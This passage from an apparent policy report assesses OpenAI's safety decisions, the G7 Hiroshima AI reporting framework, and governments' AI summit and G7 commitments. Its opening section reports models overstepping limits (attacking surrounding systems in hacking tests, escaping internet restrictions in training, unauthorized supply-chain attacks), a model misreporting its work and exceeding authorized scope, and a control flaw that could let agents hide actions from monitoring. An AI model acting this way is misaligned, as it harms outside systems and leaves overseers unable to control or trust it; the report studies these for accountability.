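The Seoul promise is easier to apply here because it requires a company to stop only if safeguards can't keep the risk below its thresholds. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it began releasing the model two days later. By OpenAI's assessment, the condition for stopping was never met. The same is true of GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI released it with a Critical rating in November, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So far, OpenAI has responded to Critical ratings by restricting access and strengthening safeguards.

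Most of the evidence on whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient comes from OpenAI's own tests. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain. The two results come from different tests and don't directly contradict each other, but the institute's result makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" without outside confirmation.

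The two-week training pause has a weaker connection to the framework. In August, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra had both added urgency to its work on safeguards. In September, it said that the pause came after the breach and was meant to strengthen the systems in which it trains models. Astra wasn't involved in the breach. A company that had just discovered its models attacking someone else's computers might well have paused without any framework, so the pause doesn't show that the threshold had an effect of its own. Still, OpenAI reported delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

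The September pause followed another incident, in which a model in training got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and using its most capable models with tools, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

This incident is a rare chance to check a company's conduct against its published rule. In August, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after the September breach, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the alert was highest-priority, staff took much longer to stop the run than OpenAI's rule allowed.

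Outsiders have also checked some of OpenAI's controls. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

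OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, looks like the most costly of the year and is the one least connected to a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

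OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Obedience and honesty are not among them. Obedience still matters indirectly, because OpenAI treats a model's respect for its limits as one of the safeguards for Critical cyber capability, so a less obedient successor to Astra might have failed on those grounds. Jain's published remarks don't make that argument. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

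In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the pauses and the held-back model as examples of slowing down to meet the company's own safety standards. In a broad sense, they probably all are. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is also consistent with the Seoul promise not to deploy models whose risks a company can't control. But only the decisions about the original Astra followed from a threshold OpenAI had published in advance, and in that case the company decided it could go ahead.

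## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

Each company that signed at Seoul wrote its safety framework in its own way, which makes the frameworks hard to compare. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched a year before Seoul, eventually produced a common public questionnaire about how organizations manage the risks of advanced AI.

The process began at the G7's Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, G7 leaders issued 11 guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and a Code of Conduct that turns them into 11 more detailed actions. On 1 December, the group's digital ministers endorsed a wider package that included both. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe this package in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* as the first of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

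### The Code's eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is guidance that governments wrote for developers. Developers can choose whether to endorse it, and one that hasn't has made no promise for a tracker to check. At the White House and in Seoul, by contrast, governments announced which companies had signed.

Much of the Code resembles the White House commitments of three months earlier. Both cover red-teaming, prizes for people who report weaknesses, insider threats, watermarking and the use of AI to address society's greatest challenges. The Code adds international technical standards and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when they test, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,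 offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The table groups the actions by purpose and keeps the Code's numbering.

| Group | Action | Most specific content | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and security | 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Internal and independent external tests, including before release | Partly, if the company publishes its tests |
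| Risk and security | 2. Deal with weaknesses and misuse after release | Monitoring for incidents and misuse | Only with inside access |
| Risk and security | 6. Invest in security | Insider-threat detection and limited access to model weights | Only with inside access |
| Risk and security | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | "Appropriate" measures and safeguards | No, because the wording sets no standard |
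| Disclosure | 3. Report capabilities and limitations | A transparency report for every significant new release | Yes |
| Disclosure | 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Setting up or joining bodies that develop shared standards | Partly, since membership is often public |
| Disclosure | 5. Adopt and disclose risk policies | Published governance policies, regularly updated | Yes for publication, no for practice |
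| Disclosure | 7. Mark AI-generated content | An identifier of the service or model that made it | Yes, where marking is technically feasible |
| Wider benefits | 8. Prioritize safety research | No amount or starting point | No |
| Wider benefits | 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | No amount or starting point | No |
| Wider benefits | 10. Advance international standards | Contributing to standards and using them | Barely, since any contribution would count |

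Only actions 3, 5 and 7 are specific enough for an outsider to check with public evidence, and action 3 is the clearest. To check it, a tracker could list a company's significant releases over a year and see whether each has a report covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and red-team results. People might still disagree about which releases were significant.

Action 6 is just as specific, but the company holds the evidence, as with the White House commitment on model weights. Most of the other actions include phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", which let the company decide how much to do, and none of the 11 actions has a deadline.

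Under the Code, organizations also should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This general prohibition is broader than the halting promise companies made at Seoul, but harder to apply, because the G7 neither asked developers to set thresholds nor named anyone to decide which risks are substantial.

The document also commits the G7 governments themselves to develop proposals for tools to monitor how organizations carry out the actions. They did so, and the result was the reporting framework.

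### From mandate to launch

In a March 2024 declaration at Trento, Italy, G7 ministers gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. G7 leaders confirmed the plan in June. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities and civil society, and tested it between 9 July and 6 September.

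The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that 20 organizations from ten countries took part in the pilot. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. None came from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year. The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September and then began shortening the text, removing overlaps with other reporting schemes and building an online form.

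The questions on risk became less specific between the draft and the final questionnaire. The draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), asked how an organization identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1" and referred respondents to the list. The final questionnaire asks instead about "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse", and none of its questions mentions weapons, offensive hacking or self-replication. Developers can still bring up these dangers, and some do, but they can now answer every question without mentioning any of them. The OECD may simply have wanted a shorter form that suited more kinds of organization.

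The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, in time for the Paris AI summit. According to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, thirteen companies had already pledged to take part. The first reports were due by 15 April.

### The questionnaire and the OECD's checks

The first version has 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Risk identification and evaluation (eight questions)
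2. Risk management and information security (eight)
3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (five)
4. Organizational governance and incident management (eight)
5. Content authentication, such as watermarking (two)
6. Research and investment in AI safety (four)
7. Advancing human and global interests (four)

Several of the questions have many parts. For example, one on security also covers how the organization protects model weights, how often it reviews its defences and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

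The most detailed outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two Washington research groups. HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process. According to the study, an organization may submit a report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in an eligible country. Eligible countries are OECD members, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) and others that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

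Whoever submits a report must attest that its contents are accurate to the best of their knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that the links in its report work. They may ask for supporting information that the public won't see, but they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers.

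The OECD publishes each report in full. It also displays the names and logos of organizations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire, which lets a company turn the G7's guidance into its own commitment. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organization's practices nor certifies that it complies.

An organization must report at least once every 12 months to stay on the list. The OECD may also remove an organization that reported information the organization didn't believe was accurate, or that acted inconsistently with its report. Removal is the only penalty. Since OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, they would probably learn of an inconsistency only if a journalist, a researcher or an employee pointed it out.

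### Two answers to one question

The first question asks how an organization defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks".

OpenAI's answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is several paragraphs long and begins with the High and Critical thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then says it rates risks by likelihood and potential impact, and sorts them into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those that require redesign, escalation or avoidance. It also lists eight areas it pays particular attention to, including privacy, bias, weak human oversight, and help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

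Anthropic (2025) answered the same question in one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

OpenAI's answer is more useful as part of a shared record because anyone can compare it with another company's and see when OpenAI gave it. But it is vague on the most important point, which risks OpenAI considers unacceptable, because it refers to "defined risk thresholds" without defining them in the answer. Anthropic's page might contain more detail, but Anthropic can edit it at any time, so people who follow the link a year apart may read different things.

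Anthropic answered most of the questions in its report with links, although it stated directly that all staff receive security and privacy training every year. It also claimed that its public documents include every type of safety information listed in one of the questions, which an outsider can check. OpenAI gave more details in the report itself. For instance, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, before releasing GPT-4o.

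Both companies answered yes when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. These yes-or-no answers can be compared exactly but are almost uninformative, because a company that reads one report a year could give the same answer as a company with a whole team reading them.

OpenAI's report also records the company's rule for models with Critical capability as it stood in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI had to apply the rule to Astra. The report is on a website that OpenAI doesn't control, which helps a tracker preserve the old wording, provided the OECD keeps old reports online after companies submit new ones.

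### Who has reported

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the 19 organizations whose reports the OECD published in April 2025. They include 12 of the 13 companies that had pledged in February to submit one. The thirteenth, Amazon, had reported by late November, when Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reports. The pledge specified who would submit a report and by what date, and all 13 companies eventually submitted one.

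The number of reporting organizations grew slowly after the first batch. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists 25 organizations with published reports as of 4 May 2026. The OECD also gives 25 as the total for the first round.

Of the 24 organizations in the Brookings study, nine are Japanese and seven are American. Canada and Germany have two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea have one each. The South Korean organization is a preparatory school. Britain, France and Italy, all G7 members, have none. Eighteen of the organizations have at least 250 employees, and three have fewer than ten.

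The reports total 500 pages, based on Bogen and colleagues' page count for each. Anthropic's is ten pages long, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. But length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, produced 43 pages even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

Only five of the 24 had signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 15 Seoul signatories that did not report include Meta, xAI, Mistral, Cohere, Nvidia, IBM and Samsung. IBM did not report even though it belongs to a group of organizations that help governments encourage developers to do so.

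G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute cannot report because they are based in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates is not an eligible country. The same rule probably excludes Chinese developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek. Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in OECD countries and could have reported at any time since February 2025, but they have not. They never promised to report, so their status should be "no commitment" rather than "not implemented".

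### What the OECD found in the reports

In September 2025 the OECD published its analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*. (Its website now describes that document as an analysis of all 25 first-round reports, but the abstract gives 20.) The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes the results as ten findings, several of which concern frontier safety:

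- Developers of highly capable models use capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.
- Larger technology companies tend to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced methods of evaluation.
- Many organizations use red-teaming, and many use AI tools to help test other AI systems.
- Companies that sell to consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information through contracts.
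- Most organizations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but only a few large firms are trying out watermarks and similar technical tools.
- A small number are exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work.

The summary has almost no figures beyond the number of reports. "Many" could mean eight of 20 or 18 of 20, so next year's analysis won't easily show whether a practice has spread. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier review of the first 19 reports, does specify that all the participants reported using several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments, limits built into the models and monitoring. But the participants include a school and a telephone company as well as OpenAI, so a practice they all report probably reveals little about frontier safety.

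These findings cover only organizations that volunteered to fill in a public questionnaire about safety. Companies with something to show are more likely to volunteer, so the results probably overstate how common these practices are in the industry. The results also rely entirely on self-reports. They show only that 20 organizations reported taking steps to make their systems more robust and secure, but a press release from the OECD (2025) opened by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to do so.

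Bogen and colleagues give some of the missing numbers for the larger set of 24:

| Feature of the report | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Describes practices across the whole company | 13 |
| Mixes company policies with details of particular models | 10 |
| Concentrates on particular models | 1 |
| Written mainly as a developer | 8 |
| Written mainly as a deployer, which uses AI that others built | 6 |
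| Written from a mixed or other point of view | 10 |

About a third of the organizations relied heavily on outside links, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers. The study also found that some developers of the largest models gave less specific information than smaller firms and pointed to policies they had published elsewhere, even though they had the resources to answer in detail and faced the most public scrutiny. The extent of this varied among the large developers, as OpenAI and Anthropic show.

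### Version 2.0

Participants in the first round had asked for clearer guidance, a simpler form, separate questions for different kinds of organization, and regular updates for new risks. Some had not known whether to write about the whole organization or a particular system. Small firms had trouble sparing the staff, and companies that build products on other developers' models often couldn't answer questions about training data.

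The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organizations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 is more structured and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Organizations can also link their answers to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

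The main purpose of the revisions was to attract more participants. In a press release, the OECD (2026) described the changes as extending the framework "beyond large model developers", with a particular focus on small and medium-sized enterprises.

More than 50 organizations had pledged to use the new version by the launch, about twice as many as had reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency, and many of the organizations are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP. At least 14 of the 24 organizations in the Brookings study also pledged. Companies kept the pledges they made in 2025, so most of the new pledges will probably lead to reports. The OECD asked organizations to report by 1 September 2026 if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

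Participation by frontier AI companies grew by much less than the overall doubling. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon pledged again, and Mistral and Cohere joined them. Mistral's report should be especially informative because the company missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. Meta and xAI are still missing from the list. Anthropic, which reported in the first round, is also missing, but it could still submit a report without having pledged.

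Wider participation is useful because most organizations that use AI did not build the underlying model, and they can cause harm by using it badly or ignoring its limits. A hospital or a bank might also learn more from a report by an organization like itself than from one by OpenAI. But a reader who wants to know whether the most capable models are safe gains little from 40 more reports by companies that don't build them.

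Bogen and colleagues had suggested avoiding this trade-off with a separate, lighter questionnaire for organizations with limited capacity, "rather than lowering expectations for the main framework". The OECD instead kept a single framework with different questions for different roles. This could work equally well, because the OECD no longer has to make every question answerable by a small consultancy and could ask model developers about thresholds, dangerous capabilities and the results of specific tests. The changes it announced concern access, structure and relevance, and none adds verification or requires developers to publish measurements.

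### Benefits and objections

Companies report that preparing their answers was more useful than they expected. Several told the OECD that it had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. It also let them compare their practices with their peers'. Others took part to reassure customers, prepare for regulation or signal support for international norms. These accounts are believable, even though they come from volunteers, because staff have to find out the answers to questions such as "how often are security measures reviewed?"

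Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. The business group praised the common format, which could make companies' safety measures easier to compare, and supported making countries' rules more compatible, which would help firms that operate in several countries. It published the statement on 14 April 2025, a day before the first reporting deadline, so its view of the reports was a prediction.

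The reports have not been as easy to compare as hoped. Bogen and colleagues found that free-text answers allowed very different organizations to take part but gave readers little basis for comparison. For example, readers can't rank one company's account of red-teaming a model against another company's general policy on testing. Bogen and colleagues recommend combining structured and open questions, adding some quantitative measures and giving examples of good answers. They also want answers to include the relevant information instead of only linking to it.

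A more basic objection is that nobody verifies the answers. Most organizations in the study did not clearly separate practices already in place from ones they were planning or trying out. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show whether it had worked. The questionnaire's wording encourages such answers, because many questions cover whether an organization does something but not how.

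The study suggests asking companies which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when they checked, and what they found. The OECD could ask this without inspecting any company. A company could still give a false answer, but it would have to name an auditor who could contradict it. The answers would be a better test of the framework's seriousness than the number of participants.

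A company that doesn't report faces no consequences, either. Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for White House commitments on which they had published nothing, so publishing nothing lowered a company's score. The OECD gives no scores, and a developer that never reports doesn't appear. Even among the 17 organizations in the task force that advised on the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

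Participants strongly oppose ranking the reports, arguing that rankings would punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This concern has some merit, because a firm that admits to a weakness could score below one that hides it, particularly when nobody checks the answers. But a company with better safeguards gets little reward if readers can't see the difference. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. The OECD could avoid an overall ranking and still publish a table of facts, such as which model developers have outside testers, which have a programme against insider threats and which declined to answer.

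These assessments also warrant some caution. The OECD runs the framework it is assessing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, give money to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since taken a policy job at Amazon's cloud business. Brookings discloses both facts, and the study's criticisms of large developers don't suggest leniency. Its survey of 110 people is weaker evidence, since the researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and online groups. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness outside those circles is probably lower.

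None of this evidence shows that the framework has made AI safer. The reports and the OECD's analysis of them are outputs, and the closest evidence of an outcome is the participants' claim that reporting improved their internal coordination. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain how their practices have changed over time and whether the framework was a reason. Yearly reports in the same format would make such changes visible, provided companies answer in the text instead of linking to pages that they later edit.

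### The Friends Group and national rules

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to bring in countries outside the G7. Members support the process voluntarily. The group had 66 countries and regions by its second meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, where it announced an action plan for the year. A Partners' Community of companies, international bodies and civil-society organizations supports the group. It began with 16 organizations in February 2025 and had 38 by the Tokyo meeting.

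Membership shows little about implementation, because a government can join without requiring anything of its companies. In 13 member countries, companies may not be eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues list Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the countries whose organizations don't qualify. Eligibility is less certain for three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the EU as a whole adheres to the OECD's recommendation. Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting organizations from every Friends Group country. This simple change would allow G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute to report.

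G7 leaders asked organizations to apply the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and accepted that countries might implement its actions differently. Some large developers now also have legal reporting duties, for example under the EU's AI Act.

CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community and supports the process, but it wants governments to go much further than voluntary reports. In a statement before the G7's 2025 summit, it welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step towards accountability but argued that voluntary commitments can't provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, prohibit AI that violates human rights and require developers to shut down systems that escape human control.

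Bogen and colleagues suggest a more modest link, in which governments and large customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems, choose partners or award funding. This would give developers a commercial reason to report without a new law, and it might persuade companies such as Meta and xAI, which have so far ignored the framework, to take part. It would also make a misleading answer more serious. A buyer that wanted to reward good safety practices would have to read the reports and ask for proof, because the OECD checks only that the company is eligible, has answered every question and has included working links.

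## What governments promised at the AI summits and the G7

Governments have also made promises about their own conduct, in the declarations of the international AI summits and the G7. In many sentences they only "recognize", "affirm" or "welcome" something, but in a few they promise an action that outsiders can check.

### Promises at the AI summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks and to support an international network of safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU made the most specific promises six months later at the AI Seoul Summit, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) focused more on jobs, access to AI and economic benefits.

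| Promise | Summit | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shared understanding of frontier AI risks | Bletchley | Ongoing | International AI Safety Report |
| Work together on further scientific reports about AI risk | Seoul | Implemented | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Create or expand safety institutes and link them | Seoul | Implemented | Network launched in November 2024 |
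| Share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines | Seoul | In progress | Joint tests in 2024 and 2025 |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Seoul | Not verifiable | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Set up an observatory on AI's energy use | Paris | Implemented, if it counts as a promise | Launched in April 2025 |
| Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and uses | New Delhi | No clear requirement | The declaration only takes note of them |

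The Paris signatories only welcomed the energy observatory, but the International Energy Agency launched it two months later. Under the Toronto coding manual, welcoming it would not count as a commitment, so a tally that followed the manual would leave the observatory out.

More than 80 countries and international organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The initiatives it notes include the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. A tracker could check whether the collection exists, but the declaration doesn't oblige any particular government to build or use it.

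### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international review of the evidence on advanced AI. About 100 experts contributed, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised them. The International AI Safety Report describes what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but it doesn't recommend policies.

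An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Seoul summit. Ministers at Seoul looked forward to the final version "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". Bengio's team published it on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit opened. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

This is the clearest success among the summit promises because anyone can read the report and check when it was published. But the goal at Bletchley was for governments to share an understanding of the risks, and publishing a report doesn't show that governments accept its findings or use them.

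### Institutes and joint tests

In the AI Seoul Summit's declaration (2024), leaders supported efforts to create or expand national AI safety institutes and to build networks between them. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which built on discussions at Bletchley about safety testing.

The institutes' network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members differed slightly from the governments behind the Seoul annex. Germany and Italy did not join in their own right, although the EU did, and Kenya joined without having been part of the annex. A tracker that used the Seoul list would therefore miss Kenya and might wrongly record failures by Germany and Italy.

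For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Exercises in 2025 covered AI agents and more languages. The institutes used these exercises mainly to improve their testing methods rather than to decide whether a model was safe to release.

The joint tests are good evidence of collaboration. But the ministers also planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate", so an institute could withhold a dataset and say that sharing it was not appropriate. They set no deadline for the testing guidelines, so "in progress" is the most suitable status.

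### The missing thresholds

Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. This could have given governments a common standard for judging the thresholds that companies promised at the same summit to set for themselves.

The statement names two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it could be able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement doesn't set a threshold for either capability, which would require specifying how much help is too much, or how reliably a model must evade oversight before governments treat the risk as severe.

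The ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Some accounts made this sound firmer than it was. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* said the countries had committed to developing shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was closer to the text, describing an agreement to develop proposals.

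Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration sets thresholds. Officials may still have discussed proposals privately, which would satisfy the Seoul wording, so the promise's status is "not verifiable". Under the Toronto rule on missing evidence, it would score −1. A tracker should at least record separately that governments have not announced shared thresholds at either later summit, because most readers will want to know that.

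### New names and different signatories

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became CAISI four months later. The international network of these institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Someone who searched only for the original names might conclude that governments had abandoned all three.

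The Seoul promise still applies to the renamed institutes because it covers "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", but changes to their mandates matter more. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone tracking frontier risks could reasonably treat it as the same institute, but a record of work on discrimination by AI systems would have to show that this part had ended.

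The signatories also changed from summit to summit. Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are not listed in the Seoul ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined at Seoul. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

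Britain and the United States refused to sign at Paris, so their status for promises made only there should be "no commitment". Their refusal didn't cancel what they had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. Both countries have changed leaders since Seoul, however, and it is less clear how far the new governments feel bound by those earlier texts. The British government's website labels its Seoul documents as the work of the previous Conservative government, but this doesn't withdraw Britain from them.

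### How the G7 Research Group grades governments

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group has published annual reports on compliance with G7 promises since 1996. The latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and describes a process with three main steps.

1. **Selection.** The group counted 148 commitments and chose 20 to assess. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026), a background book for the next summit, says the choice reflected the spread of subjects and the Canadian presidency's priorities.
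2. **Scoring.** Analysts searched public sources for action between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. They gave each of the seven countries and the EU +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, or −1 for failure or action against the commitment.
3. **Conversion.** They averaged the eight scores and turned the average, *s*, into a percentage with the formula (*s* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

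Even the first step requires some judgement. *G7 France*, by the same two people (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026), gives the number of commitments at Kananaskis as 150.

Two of the 20 commitments were about AI. In one, leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, including support for access to computing power. In the other, they promised to adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems and supply chains.

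| Member | AI for smaller firms | AI for energy |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 |
| France | +1 | +1 |
| Germany | +1 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | +1 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | +1 |
| European Union | +1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.75 | +0.75 |

For smaller firms, six scores of +1 and two of 0 give an average of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The percentage is then (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 87.5, which the group rounds to 88%. The energy commitment gets the same result, although different members fell short.

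Because only eight members are scored, changing the judgement on one of them from 0 (partial compliance) to +1 (full compliance) adds 6.25 percentage points. The commitment on smaller firms scored 75% in the interim assessment, which ended on 28 December 2025. Its later rise to 88% is equivalent to two members moving from partial to full compliance.

The group counts both AI commitments among six on the digital economy, three of which are on quantum technology. The six averaged 83% at the interim stage. Their final scores average 91%, compared with 80% for all 20 commitments and 94% for the digital commitments of the 2024 summit.

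### What the percentages leave out

The two AI scores don't measure frontier safety, since both commitments promote the use of AI. This focus partly reflects the leaders' discussions at the summit, which mostly left out governance of the leading AI models, according to Shamir and Khullar (2025) in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

The sample is also small. *G7 France* (Scott, 2026) reports that leaders made a record 70 commitments on AI, quantum and other digital technology in 2025, and that just over 67% of them, or about 47, were about AI. The group scored only around 4% of these AI commitments. A sample of 20 commitments across many subjects may represent the summit's agenda fairly, but it includes too few on AI to show how well governments keep their AI promises in general.

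The conversion formula also gives a higher figure than the share of scores that show full compliance. Across the 20 commitments, the group gave 160 scores: 106 of +1, 45 of 0 and nine of −1. Members complied in full in 66% of cases, but the headline figure is 80%. Both figures are correct, but most readers would probably take "80% compliance" to mean that governments had kept four out of five promises.

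Loose wording makes a high score easier to get. The promise to "sustain" investment for smaller firms sets no amount, so an existing programme could be enough to meet it. The 88% score doesn't measure whether more firms adopted AI or whether those that did became more productive.

By contrast, leaders promised to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals and said what it would contain. No member earned +1 for this commitment, and its score of 31% was the lowest of all. A missing roadmap is easier to notice than a lack of "support". But vague promises can also score low, as did one to "foster a common understanding" of how states repress people abroad, which scored only 56%.

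The method still has strengths. The group says it receives no direct financial support for the report. It scores every member on the same scale and publishes the individual scores, so readers can recalculate the results. It also invites corrections, which are useful because the report has some errors. For example, its summary gives 94% for the commitment on border management, while its tables give 100%.

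It is too early to grade the promises that leaders made at the June 2026 G7 summit in Evian, France. If the G7 Research Group keeps to its usual schedule, the scoring period won't end until shortly before the 2027 summit. The group has separately compared the Evian documents with goals that each member set beforehand. That comparison shows whose priorities got into the text, but it doesn't measure what governments do afterwards.

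### Did the United States and China meet by November?

The US–China AI dialogue should be easy to track because it involves only two governments and had an early deadline. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

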